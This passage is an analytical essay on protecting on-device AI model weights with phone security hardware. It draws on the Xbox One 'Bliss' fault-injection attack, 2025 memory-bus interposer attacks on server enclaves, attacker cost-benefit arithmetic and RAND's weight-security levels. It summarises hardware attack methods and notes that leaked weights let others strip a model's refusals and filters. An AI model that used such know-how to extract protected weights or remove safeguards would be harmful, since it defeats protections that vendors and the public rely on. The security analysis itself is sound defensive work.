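Microsoft could also replace almost all of the Xbox One's software. In the abstract of his talk, Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), security researcher Markus Gaasedelen explains that the keys change between software versions, so breaking one version does not let an attacker decrypt the next. The boot ROM cannot be replaced, so Microsoft kept it very small and filled it with defences against fault injection.

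### Copied games and the Bliss attack

People copied games from the console before anyone broke the boot ROM. In July 2024 a hobbyist group released a tool that used a scripting feature in one commercial game (Xbox One Research, 2024). A script in that game could make the console open another game's encrypted package and send out the contents. The tool failed on newer system software, but within weeks the group had a method that also worked on some newer versions.

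The console had to decrypt a game for anyone with a licence to play it. The script took advantage of this, so the group did not need the security processor's keys. A phone similarly has to decrypt a model for its owner.

The boot ROM fell in 2026, more than twelve years after the console's launch, when Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss. It briefly lowers the chip's supply voltage twice during start-up. The first disturbance stops the security processor from switching on its memory protection, and the second makes it run the attacker's code. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the chance of each at about 1%, so both succeed in about

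0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of attempts, or one in 10,000. At an assumed one attempt per second, the average wait would be nearly three hours. Finding the right settings took far longer, with millions of restarts. Gaasedelen could not see inside the chip and had to infer what it was doing from its power use and other external signals.

To repeat the Xbox One attack, an owner has to remove some capacitors from the circuit board and add a small programmable controller, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. The attack works only on the original 2013 hardware, not on the later One S and One X, and Microsoft cannot patch it. On a vulnerable console, the attacker can decrypt games and firmware and run any software, according to *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026).

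### Is twelve years a good guide for a phone?

The protection lasted long enough for Microsoft. By 2026 newer consoles had largely replaced the Xbox One, and TechSpot judged that the attack posed little practical threat to the company. Many Xbox Ones had spent the whole time with people who could take them apart, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that anyone with physical access to a device can always break its security quickly.

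The design probably deserves only part of the credit. In crtasm's forum thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, several readers argued that few people had a reason to attack the console, since most of its games were also available on PCs. Owners could also run their own software through an official developer mode, which they had to register for. One reader recalled a Microsoft developer describing this as a deliberate way to separate hobbyists from pirates. These are forum comments, but Steil had earlier made a similar argument in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*. He argued that the first Xbox had three times as many attackers as necessary because one security system locked out Linux users, hobbyist programmers and pirates.

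A valuable AI model might attract more determined attackers than an old console. Chen's $600 target suited a person who wanted free games. By the same reasoning, an attack would have to cost more than $1 million to deter a competitor who could save that much by copying a model. That is over 1,600 times Chen's target.

Copied games also have limited use. An ordinary Xbox One won't run unsigned software, so everyone who downloads a decrypted game still needs a modified console or an emulator. Model weights run on any suitable computer, so a model is protected only until the first person extracts it. For some Xbox games, the first extraction happened in 2024 or earlier.

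Designers can do better than the 2013 console, though. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) lists protection against such disturbances among the One X's features. Nobody has published a successful version of Bliss for the One X, but few people may have tried.

### What a console has that a phone lacks

Microsoft designed the console's security as a single system. The nearest equivalent among phones is Apple's.

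| | Xbox One | Android phones | iPhones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the security design | Microsoft, which designed the chip with AMD | The chip maker, the phone maker, Google and sometimes a separate TEE supplier | Apple |
| Hardware to defend | A few versions of one console | Many models and chip types | A small range, with several generations of chips in use |
| Outside code | Games run in their own virtual machine | Chip and phone makers add drivers and start-up code; users install apps | Users install apps, but Apple controls the system software |
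| Encryption of main memory | A separate key for each virtual machine | Depends on the chip; TrustZone alone does not provide it | Documented for the Secure Enclave's region |

When one company is in charge, a flaw in one layer is less likely to be left with no supplier taking responsibility for it, as happened in the dispute between MediaTek, Trustonic and Ledger. Because there are few hardware versions, attackers can't choose the weakest of twenty chips. Games run in a separate virtual machine, so even a hostile game has to get past Microsoft's hypervisor before it reaches the low-level software.

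Microsoft also had a financial reason to resist owners, because it earned money on each game. An Android phone maker gains little from protecting another company's model and would have to buy a more expensive chip. The model's vendor would probably have to pay for that protection or make its own phones.

Parts of the console's design have already spread to other devices. Microsoft (2020) announced that it would bring the Xbox One's security processor, under the name Pluton, to PC chips from AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Microsoft says nobody can remove the information inside Pluton, even with "complete physical possession of the PC". But it describes that information as credentials, encryption keys and personal data, which take up far less space than a language model.

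### Why a secure element cannot run the model

A secure element can hold the strictest certificates, at AVA_VAN.5, partly because it runs little code and has few connections to the outside. Because the circuit is small, its maker can also surround it with sensors and have it repeat important checks.

A language model needs the opposite. Take one with a billion weights at four bits each, or 500 megabytes in total. Suppose a secure element could receive 1 megabyte per second and do 100 million multiplications per second, which are round numbers for illustration. The model uses almost every weight for each token, so one token would take about

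500 MB ÷ 1 MB/s = 500 seconds

to bring in the weights, plus 10 seconds of arithmetic. An answer of 200 tokens would take more than 28 hours.

A larger secure chip could store all the weights internally, but it would be expensive. The densest on-chip memory in a 5-nanometre process takes up about 0.021 square micrometres per bit. The model has 4 billion bits, so the memory cells alone would cover

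4 × 10⁹ × 0.021 μm² ≈ 84 mm²

which is close to the size of a phone's entire main chip. The phone would then need its usual chip as well, and a model eight times as large would still not fit. For now, the weights have to go in ordinary memory chips.

So the secure element protects only the key, which has to reach the main chip before the phone can use the model. If the key travels unencrypted, the owner can read it by tapping the wires, as hackers did on the first Xbox. Many PCs have the same weakness because, according to Harrison and colleagues, their separate security chips usually send keys unencrypted by default. Microsoft cited attacks on the connection between the security chip and the main processor as a reason for putting Pluton inside the processor.

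Encrypting the connection between the security processor and the main chip, or building the security processor into the main chip, protects the key in transit but not the decrypted weights in main memory.

### What memory encryption adds

Memory encryption protects the data in memory from an owner who taps the wires or removes the memory chip. Harrison and colleagues describe the general aim as forcing an attacker to attack the main chip instead of the circuit board, which usually costs far more.

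The protection depends on how the chip encrypts. Most current server processors calculate the ciphertext C roughly as

C = E(K, address, data)

where K is a key inside the processor. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until K changes. An observer can't decrypt it directly, but can see when a value repeats. A stronger design adds a number n that changes with every write:

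C = E(K, address, n, data)

Repeated values then look different each time. The processor can also store a short check code with each block to detect changes to the block. If the check code includes n, it also reveals when someone has put back an old block.

The version of SGX that Intel dropped from consumer processors used a number that changed on every write. Intel dropped that version partly because the changing number hurt performance, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). *TEE Anchor* also describes waiting for a robust hardware fix in current servers as unrealistic.

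### The 2025 attacks on server memory

In 2025 researchers showed, in three main attacks, that the simpler kind of encryption can fail against cheap equipment. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory module and its slot.

The WireTap attack, from September, monitors the encrypted memory traffic of Intel's SGX on older DDR4 memory and builds a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to likely values. It produced a key for signing attestations in less than 45 minutes with under $1,000 of hardware, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The researchers used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network, which then sent them a shared secret.

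TEE.fail, from October, extended the method to newer DDR5 memory and to Intel and AMD processors, at a similar cost. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted private signing keys even with AMD's ciphertext-hiding feature on. The publication found no evidence that criminals had used the attack.

Battering RAM is a more active attack and much cheaper. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects some memory addresses to places the attacker controls. On Intel's SGX, this let the researchers read and change protected memory at will.

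The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no countermeasures because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel says this kind of memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers and does not stop them from altering or replaying data. It says an integrity feature on some newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

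Not everyone accepts that reply. A security specialist named Moore, quoted by Wombatech (2025), was surprised that Intel and AMD could exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". The article's writer also found more than a dozen organisations that had made confusing, misleading or false public assurances on this subject. Still, servers are usually in guarded buildings, and Intel advises customers to consider who has physical control of the machine. *TEE Anchor* develops this idea into a technical scheme in which an organisation vouches for its own servers. Neither approach can help a model vendor that wants to stop a phone's owner, because the owner has physical control of the phone.

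### Would the attacks work on a phone?

The published attacks on servers would not transfer directly to phones. Servers use removable memory modules, while phone memory is soldered in place, often on top of the main chip. An attacker would have to remove the memory without damaging it and build a much smaller interposer. That would be slow, delicate work, though one success would be enough.

WireTap and TEE.fail would also have trouble reading weights directly. They recognise data that has few possible values or repeats in a useful way. A typical 16-byte encryption block would hold 32 four-bit weights, with up to

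2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

possible combinations. Real weights are less varied than that, but still far too varied for a complete dictionary. The keys are more exposed. If an owner could extract a phone's attestation key, an ordinary computer could pose as an approved phone, and the vendor's server would send it the model. An attack like Battering RAM could expose the weights themselves.

A phone could protect model weights with less overhead than a server needs to protect general data, because the weights don't change while the model is running. The chip could choose a new key each time it loads the model and attach a check code to each block, without keeping a counter for every write. An 8-byte code for every 64 bytes would add 12.5%, or about 63 megabytes for a 500-megabyte model. The attestation key and other small secrets could stay in on-chip memory. This is only a sketch, and the chip would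 still have to resist fault injection, since Bliss took over the processor that controlled the Xbox One's memory keys.

### Repair and independent research

A phone with all these protections would be a sealed system, which would also affect owners who have no interest in a model, for example when they need a repair. Harrison and colleagues advise designers to authenticate important components, and mention research in which a malicious replacement screen took control of a phone. But authentication can also reject a harmless part from an independent repair shop. Microsoft gave the Xbox 360's disc drive a key unique to each console, so an owner couldn't simply fit another drive.

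US law makes a narrow exception for this problem. In 2021 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exceptions to the ban on bypassing copy protection, allowed people to bypass a game console's locks to repair its disc drive, provided they restored the protection afterwards. The exception does not cover other console repairs.

Independent researchers face a similar obstacle. Ledger found both MediaTek flaws by attacking phones in its possession, and a phone that resisted Ledger would also have kept it from finding flaws that thieves could use. Legal risk can keep findings private too. Harrison and colleagues report that some hackers withheld attacks that used Microsoft's key against the first Xbox because they feared breaking US copyright law.

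With AI models, outsiders may want to study the hidden material. The published copies of Apple's safety files show which words and phrases the company filters, while Tesla's protections kept crash investigators from accessing a car's recordings. A vendor could give selected researchers access, but it would then be choosing its own inspectors. Strong locks do stop thieves, and a maker can still invite attacks on a sealed device and pay for the results. Security and outside scrutiny conflict most when only the maker can decide who gets access.

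### Who should control the phone?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, has long argued that security hardware should work for the owner. Seth Schoen made that case for the group in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003), when PC makers were planning to add attestation. Schoen accepted most of the new hardware, including protected memory and secure storage, but objected to attestation that reports every change to the software, even changes the owner wants. A website or software company could use such reports to refuse anyone using a rival browser or a modified program.

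Schoen proposed a feature called owner override, which would let an owner who was physically at the computer choose what the attestation reported, even if the report was false. Malware could not do this remotely, so attestation would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. But another company could no longer use attestation to enforce rules against the owner.

The hardware industry did not adopt the idea. It mainly argued that attestation is useless to the other party if the owner can falsify it. For example, an employer could not tell whether a worker's laptop was safe, and players could not rely on a game to exclude cheats. Content owners add that they can license films and games for home devices only if the devices enforce the terms, and that creators need to be paid. Apple also objected when EFF sought a legal exception for owners to jailbreak their phones, arguing that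 jailbreaking infringed its copyright and made phones less safe and reliable. US regulators granted the exception in 2010.

Security is another argument against override. Criminals who persuade people to install harmful apps could also persuade them to falsify a report. An abusive partner with the phone and its passcode could falsify one directly. A warning and a physical button would reduce these risks but not remove them.

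Owner override would leave most protection of the user's own keys intact, since it doesn't reveal them to malware or a thief. But it would completely remove a model vendor's protection, because the owner could modify the phone, have it report that it was unmodified, and receive the weights.

Bootloader unlocking and the Xbox's developer mode offer a compromise. Owners can run their own software, but the device reports this truthfully and vendors can withhold their services. A vendor could then keep its AI model off unlocked phones while still letting owners unlock them. If Steil is right, this compromise also gives hobbyists less reason to help break the locks.

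The compromise still restricts owners. Users in the forum thread complained that developer mode limited the memory available to their programs and was unavailable on consoles Microsoft had banned. Similarly, an owner who unlocks a phone may lose AI features, and would lose much more if banks and other essential services also refused unlocked phones. Withholding one optional model is easier to justify than withholding services people need in daily life.

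## When is it worth binding a model to phone hardware?

Binding a model to phone hardware means encrypting its weights so that only an approved phone's security hardware can unlock them. This makes most sense for a model that a rival would pay to copy but whose leak the vendor could survive. A model worth little rarely justifies more than basic encryption, and a model whose leak would be a disaster belongs on a server. The vendor has to estimate how much a copy is worth to an attacker and how much the cheapest way to get one would cost.

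### What an attacker compares

Professional hackers, Arm argues, will not spend more on an attack than they expect to earn from it. Stealing a model earns less than the model's full value, because the attacker could use an open-weight model instead, one whose developer has published the weights. The gain from stealing is therefore

G = value of the vendor's model − value of the best open model

with both values measured by what the models are worth to the attacker.

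An attacker can read the weights from an app's ordinary memory, attack the chip or bribe one of the vendor's employees. They can also train an imitation on the model's answers, which works even when a phone hides the weights. The profit from each route is

profit = f × G − C

C is the cost, including failed attempts and legal risk. f is the share of the gain that the result delivers, which is 1 for an exact copy and usually less for an imitation. The attacker gives up only if every route loses money.

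Closing one route of attack helps only to the extent that the next one is less profitable for the attacker. Nayan and colleagues describe a hypothetical contest between an attacker who wants to copy a model and the developer of the health app that uses it to diagnose skin cancer and other conditions. The developer encrypts the model file, so the attacker reads the model from memory. The developer then moves the model into the trusted execution environment (TEE), so the attacker studies the traffic between the TEE and the normal world. When the developer scrambles that traffic, the attacker trains an imitation on the app's answers.

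Imitation is also harder to detect and limit on a phone than on a server. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends that companies limit how many answers each account can get and watch for suspicious questions. A vendor can't do either if the owner keeps the phone offline.

### Three models with illustrative numbers

The table applies the formula to a small app model, a phone maker's general assistant and a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The last column is hypothetical, because frontier models take up terabytes, according to RAND, and nobody could ship one on a phone today.

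| | Small app model | Phone maker's assistant | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the attacker | $50,000 | $5 million | $500 million |
| Value of the best open model | $30,000 | $4 million | $300 million |
| Gain from stealing (G) | $20,000 | $1 million | $200 million |
| Profit from reading unguarded memory, at $2,000 | $18,000 | $998,000 | About $200 million |
| Profit from attacking the chip, at $250,000 | −$230,000 | $750,000 | About $200 million |
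| Profit from an imitation | $11,000 (C = $5,000, f = 0.8) | $300,000 (C = $200,000, f = 0.5) | $60 million (C = $20 million, f = 0.4) |
| Profit from bribing an insider | −$30,000 (C = $50,000) | $500,000 (C = $500,000) | $195 million (C = $5 million) |

Almost all these figures are assumptions. The $2,000 for copying a model with software is an estimate from *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025). The $250,000 is the sum of $90,000 of labour for an attack like Ledger's, another $90,000 for writing altered start-up software, and $70,000 for equipment and ruined phones.

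For the small app model, attacking the chip is never profitable. Protecting the memory reduces the attacker's gain by only $7,000, because they can still make $11,000 from an imitation. The vendor might reasonably encrypt the file and add no further protection.

The assistant is a better candidate for hardware protection. Once its weights are in protected memory, an attacker's most profitable option is to attack the chip, for a profit of $750,000. Making the chip harder to attack is useful until an attack costs $500,000. Beyond that, bribing staff is more profitable, and the vendor would do better to spend the money on controlling staff access. RAND warns that a recruiter can easily pretend to be someone else, for example by paying an employee to try out a harmless-looking product.

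For the frontier model, every attack route is profitable. Even if attacking the chip cost a hundred times as much, the attacker would still make $175 million. Keeping the model on a server removes the two routes that go through the phone, and no realistic improvement to the phone would do the same.

The formula leaves out some attackers. RAND points out that a state that already has an attack tool pays much less to reuse it than it paid to develop it. At $10,000 per use, a chip attack would be profitable even against the small app model. Other people attack devices for prestige or fun, as Arm says, and whoever posted Gemini Nano's weights online had no obvious way to profit. The formula is therefore a better guide to the behavior of a rival company than to that of an expert with these motives.

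### How quickly a copy loses its value

As open models improve, there is less to gain from stealing a given model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. An older comparison by Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that developers more often tune small open models to particular tests, so the real gap may be somewhat longer. A company that stayed at a fixed level of capability would therefore struggle to keep a market advantage, as Epoch AI concluded in its review of 2025.

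There is less evidence for models small enough for a phone. Tunguz, an investor, wrote in April 2026 that Google's free Gemma 4 E4B, running on a phone, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o's release. The comparison appears to rest on a single coding test, so the two models may differ a good deal on other tasks.

Suppose the gain halves every six months. After t months it is

G(t) = G₀ × 2^(−t/6)

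and an attack that costs C stops paying after

t = 6 × log₂(G₀/C)

months. For the assistant, with G₀ = $1 million and C = $250,000, that is 12 months. A phone that resists attack for a year has then done its job. A team that finished an attack three months after release, about the time Ledger's engineers needed, would still find about $707,000 of value left, nearly three times the cost. The frontier model would have to stay secret for 58 months.

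Models that depend on private data can keep their value for longer. If a hospital group trained a diagnostic model on records that developers of open models can't get, progress in general-purpose models may hardly reduce its value. A copy of a fraud detector is also useful to fraudsters for as long as banks use the original.

### What each measure stops

A vendor can combine several measures. Most of them do nothing about a version that has already leaked, as the last column shows.

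| Measure | Whom it stops | What it leaves | Use after one successful extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Anyone who copies only the app package or stored files | Decrypted weights in memory | None for that version |
| Releasing keys only to phones that prove their state | Owners with modified or outdated software | Unknown flaws, chip attacks and stolen attestation keys | Can keep later versions off phones with a known flaw |
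| Refusing weak chip types | Owners who rely on a known chip flaw | Attacks on the remaining types | Can keep later versions off the broken type |
| A separate key for each phone | People who share a key to unlock other phones' downloads | The same weights behind every key | None for that version |
| Short-lived keys | Owners who keep a phone offline and wait for a flaw | Copies made before the key expires, and flaws in the software that enforces the expiry | None for that version |
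| Frequent replacement of the model | Attackers slower than the release cycle | Attackers who can repeat the extraction | Makes the leaked copy outdated sooner |
| Marks that trace a leaked copy | Owners who fear identification, and companies that would use the copy openly | Private or anonymous use | Can identify the source and support legal action |
| Keeping the most valuable part on a server | Anyone who attacks only the phone | Imitation, insiders and break-ins at the server | The part on the server stays secret |

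Encrypted storage adds so little overhead that a vendor with something to protect should nearly always use it. Encrypting part of the model can be enough. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts part of a large model and the small adapters that specialise it for a task, so that only authorised users get the intended behaviour. It keeps the keys in a TEE or similar hardware. Its threat model excludes physical side-channel attacks and leaked keys, so it protects the stored files and relies on the phone for all other protection.

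A vendor that refuses weak phones loses customers. Suppose a leak would cost the assistant's vendor $3 million, and its 5 million users, spread evenly over 20 chip types, bring in $1 each. One type has a 30% chance of a leak and the others 5% each. Refusing the weak type lowers the chance of at least one leak from 73.6% to 62.3%, which saves about $340,000 in expected losses and gives up $250,000 in revenue. If all 20 types carried a 5% risk, refusing ten of them would lower the chance from 64% to 40%, which would save about $720,000 but give up $2.5 million. On these numbers, the vendor should refuse the weak type and accept the rest.

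Frequent replacement can also disappoint. Suppose the vendor releases a new version every three months, and each is worth $250,000 to an attacker. A chip attack that costs $250,000 to develop and $10,000 per use would lose $10,000 on one version. Over four versions, it would earn

4 × $250,000 − ($250,000 + 4 × $10,000) = $710,000

If the flaw is in the boot ROM, the attacker can use it again with every release. The vendor also has to stop supplying releases to the affected phones, which it can do only if it knows about the flaw.

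To trace a copy that appears online to one phone, the vendor has to give each phone slightly different weights. But the phone's buyer may have paid cash, and two owners who compare their copies can see where the weights differ. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which varies models between devices for another reason, warns that someone who analyses copies from several devices could reconstruct the original. Tracing is likely to deter a company that has customers and a reputation more than an anonymous hobbyist.

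Keeping part of the model on a server works best if the phone's part is a separate model. For example, Apple's phones run a small language model, while a larger one runs in Apple's private cloud, according to RSAC's *Rotten Apples*. Someone who copied the small model would get none of the large one's weights.

Splitting one model between phone and server gives the attacker a head start. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), which concerns models that several parties train and run together, uses a measure called the excludability ratio. In outline, it is

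E = computing needed to obtain an equivalent model / computing needed to train one from scratch

For a thief who has all the weights, E is zero. A thief with only some of them can keep those fixed and train the rest, so E may be well below one. If training from scratch costs $10 million and E is 0.3, the thief saves $7 million by using the weights on the phone. A vendor should test how much a thief could save this way before assuming that half the weights are useless without the other half.

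Li proposes binding a model to hardware more literally, by building the weights into a dedicated chip's wiring so that there is no file or memory to copy. Li estimates that this would raise the cost of extraction from $2,000 to over $50,000, which would deter theft of the small app model but not of the assistant. The design exists only as simulations and a partial prototype, and a model with 1.1 billion weights would need a 520-square-millimetre chip, several times the size of a phone's main chip. Replacing the model would also require making a new chip, so the vendor would lose one of the few measures that still help after a leak.

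### Harms beyond lost sales

A leak can also hurt people who never bought or sold the model. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that once weights are widely available, others can modify the model without its developer's involvement. They can train away its refusals and leave out safeguards that are outside the weights. For example, RSAC says Apple's phone model appears to have filters that check its inputs and outputs. Anyone running a copy elsewhere could omit those filters.

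How much harm a stolen model adds depends on which models are already available. If an open model of similar ability exists, a malicious user can remove its safeguards and has little need for a stolen one. The danger is greater when the stolen model can do something harmful that no open model can, and such a model shouldn't be on a phone.

Copying even a small model can do harm if the copy helps someone fool the original. An attacker who has the weights can work out which tiny changes to an image would make the model misread it, and every phone with the same weights will tend to make the same mistake. If the model decides whether a face matches the owner's or whether a picture is abusive, the owners of those phones would be at risk even if nobody had touched their phones.

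Zhang and colleagues tested common defences against this on a small neural network. They gave some protection against an attacker who had no copy of the model, but almost none against one who did. Only retraining the model with different settings helped, and doing that for every user would be very expensive.

The VeilNN system produces a variant of the model for each user without full retraining. It adds components whose effects cancel out, slightly alters the weights and rearranges the layers, while keeping accuracy similar. This reduced the success of attacks developed on one copy and used against another by 49% on average and 81% at best, so many attacks would still work. The experiments covered image models and other fairly simple networks, so they provide little evidence about language models.

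Researchers have paid little attention to defences of this kind. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed research on phones and similar devices and found that about a third of the attack papers were about fooling models, but none of the defence papers addressed that problem. An attacker does not always need the weights to fool a model. In 2025 RSAC reported a way to mislead Apple's phone model, without mentioning copied weights. Apple strengthened its protections in March 2026.

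A leaked model can also expose the people whose data trained it. Nayan and colleagues note that having the weights makes it easier to test whether a particular person's records were in the training data. For a medical model, knowing that someone's records were included could be enough to reveal a diagnosis.

A vendor that counts only its own lost sales will spend too little on preventing these harms, because much of the harm falls on other people. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* similarly argues that AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property, but that market forces alone won't solve the problem. Suppose a leak would cost the assistant's vendor $3 million and everyone else $6 million. A measure that cuts the chance of a leak by 10 percentage points is worth $300,000 to the vendor and $900,000 to society as a whole. If the measure costs $500,000, the vendor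 will skip it even though its benefit to society exceeds its cost.

### What RAND's guidance implies for phones

RAND addressed *Securing AI Model Weights* to companies that develop frontier models. It defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
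| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

From level 2 upwards, RAND's benchmark requires companies to store weights only on servers, not on local devices such as laptops. RAND's later guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, repeats the rule for deployed models. Storing weights on a phone breaks this rule however good the phone's security chip is, because the rule is about where the weights are.

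Phones can have some of the features that RAND requires at higher security levels. Level 4 requires confidential computing, which keeps weights in isolated, encrypted memory while a computer uses them. A phone with Arm's newer architecture could offer something similar. But each level includes all the requirements of the levels below, so RAND also expects the machine to be in a guarded building and only a few people to be allowed to use it. The phone would therefore still fail level 2.

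RAND's guidance doesn't forbid AI models on phones. RAND excludes models whose weights are not critical to protect, and says its benchmarks are for information rather than compliance. It also assumes that a model takes up terabytes, which makes transferring it easier to notice, whereas a model for a phone can fit on a memory card. The sensible reading is that a vendor should first decide whether the weights are critical, keep them on servers if they are, and otherwise decide on commercial grounds whether to use phone hardware.

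A vendor must also avoid using the same weights in its data centre and on phones. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes exploiting less secure copies of sensitive data. If a company guarded a model at level 3 in its data centre but sent identical weights to a million phones, the weights would be only as secure as they are on the phones.

Someone who copies a model from a phone gets its weights, but can also study its structure and perhaps see how the vendor made it small enough to fit. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to the methods and know-how behind AI systems, which unlike weights can't be isolated in one file.

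### Useful friction or false confidence?

Hardware protection doesn't have to be perfect to be worthwhile. Most people who would copy a model file from a folder will not buy a pulse generator to extract it from a protected phone, and the skilled professionals who still could have other targets to choose from. Delay also helps. If a thief's potential gain halves every six months, delaying the first extraction by a year removes three-quarters of it.

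Critics can reply that protection encourages vendors to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Suppose shipping a model on phones would earn $1 million and a leak would cost $3 million. Without protection, the vendor expects a 90% chance of a leak and keeps the model on a server, because shipping it would lose $1.7 million on average. Then a chip maker offers protected memory. The vendor believes that this lowers the chance to 10%, so it ships the model and expects to make $700,000. If the true chance is 50%, it loses

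$1 million − 0.5 × $3 million = −$500,000

on average. The hardware nearly halved the risk, yet the vendor is worse off than if it had never been offered the hardware.

For a vendor that would have shipped the model anyway, the same hardware is well worth its cost, because lowering the chance of a leak from 90% to 50% saves an expected $1.2 million. People who disagree about whether the protection is worthwhile can therefore both be right about the same phone, since the answer depends on whether the protection changes the vendor's decision to ship.

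A cautious vendor could ship a model only if it would still do so knowing the weights would leak within a year, and then choose only the measures that save more than they cost. This rule would keep some models off phones where they would have been profitable. In the example, shipping is profitable whenever the chance of a leak is below one in three, but the vendor would need good evidence that the chance is that low, and nobody has measured it for any phone.
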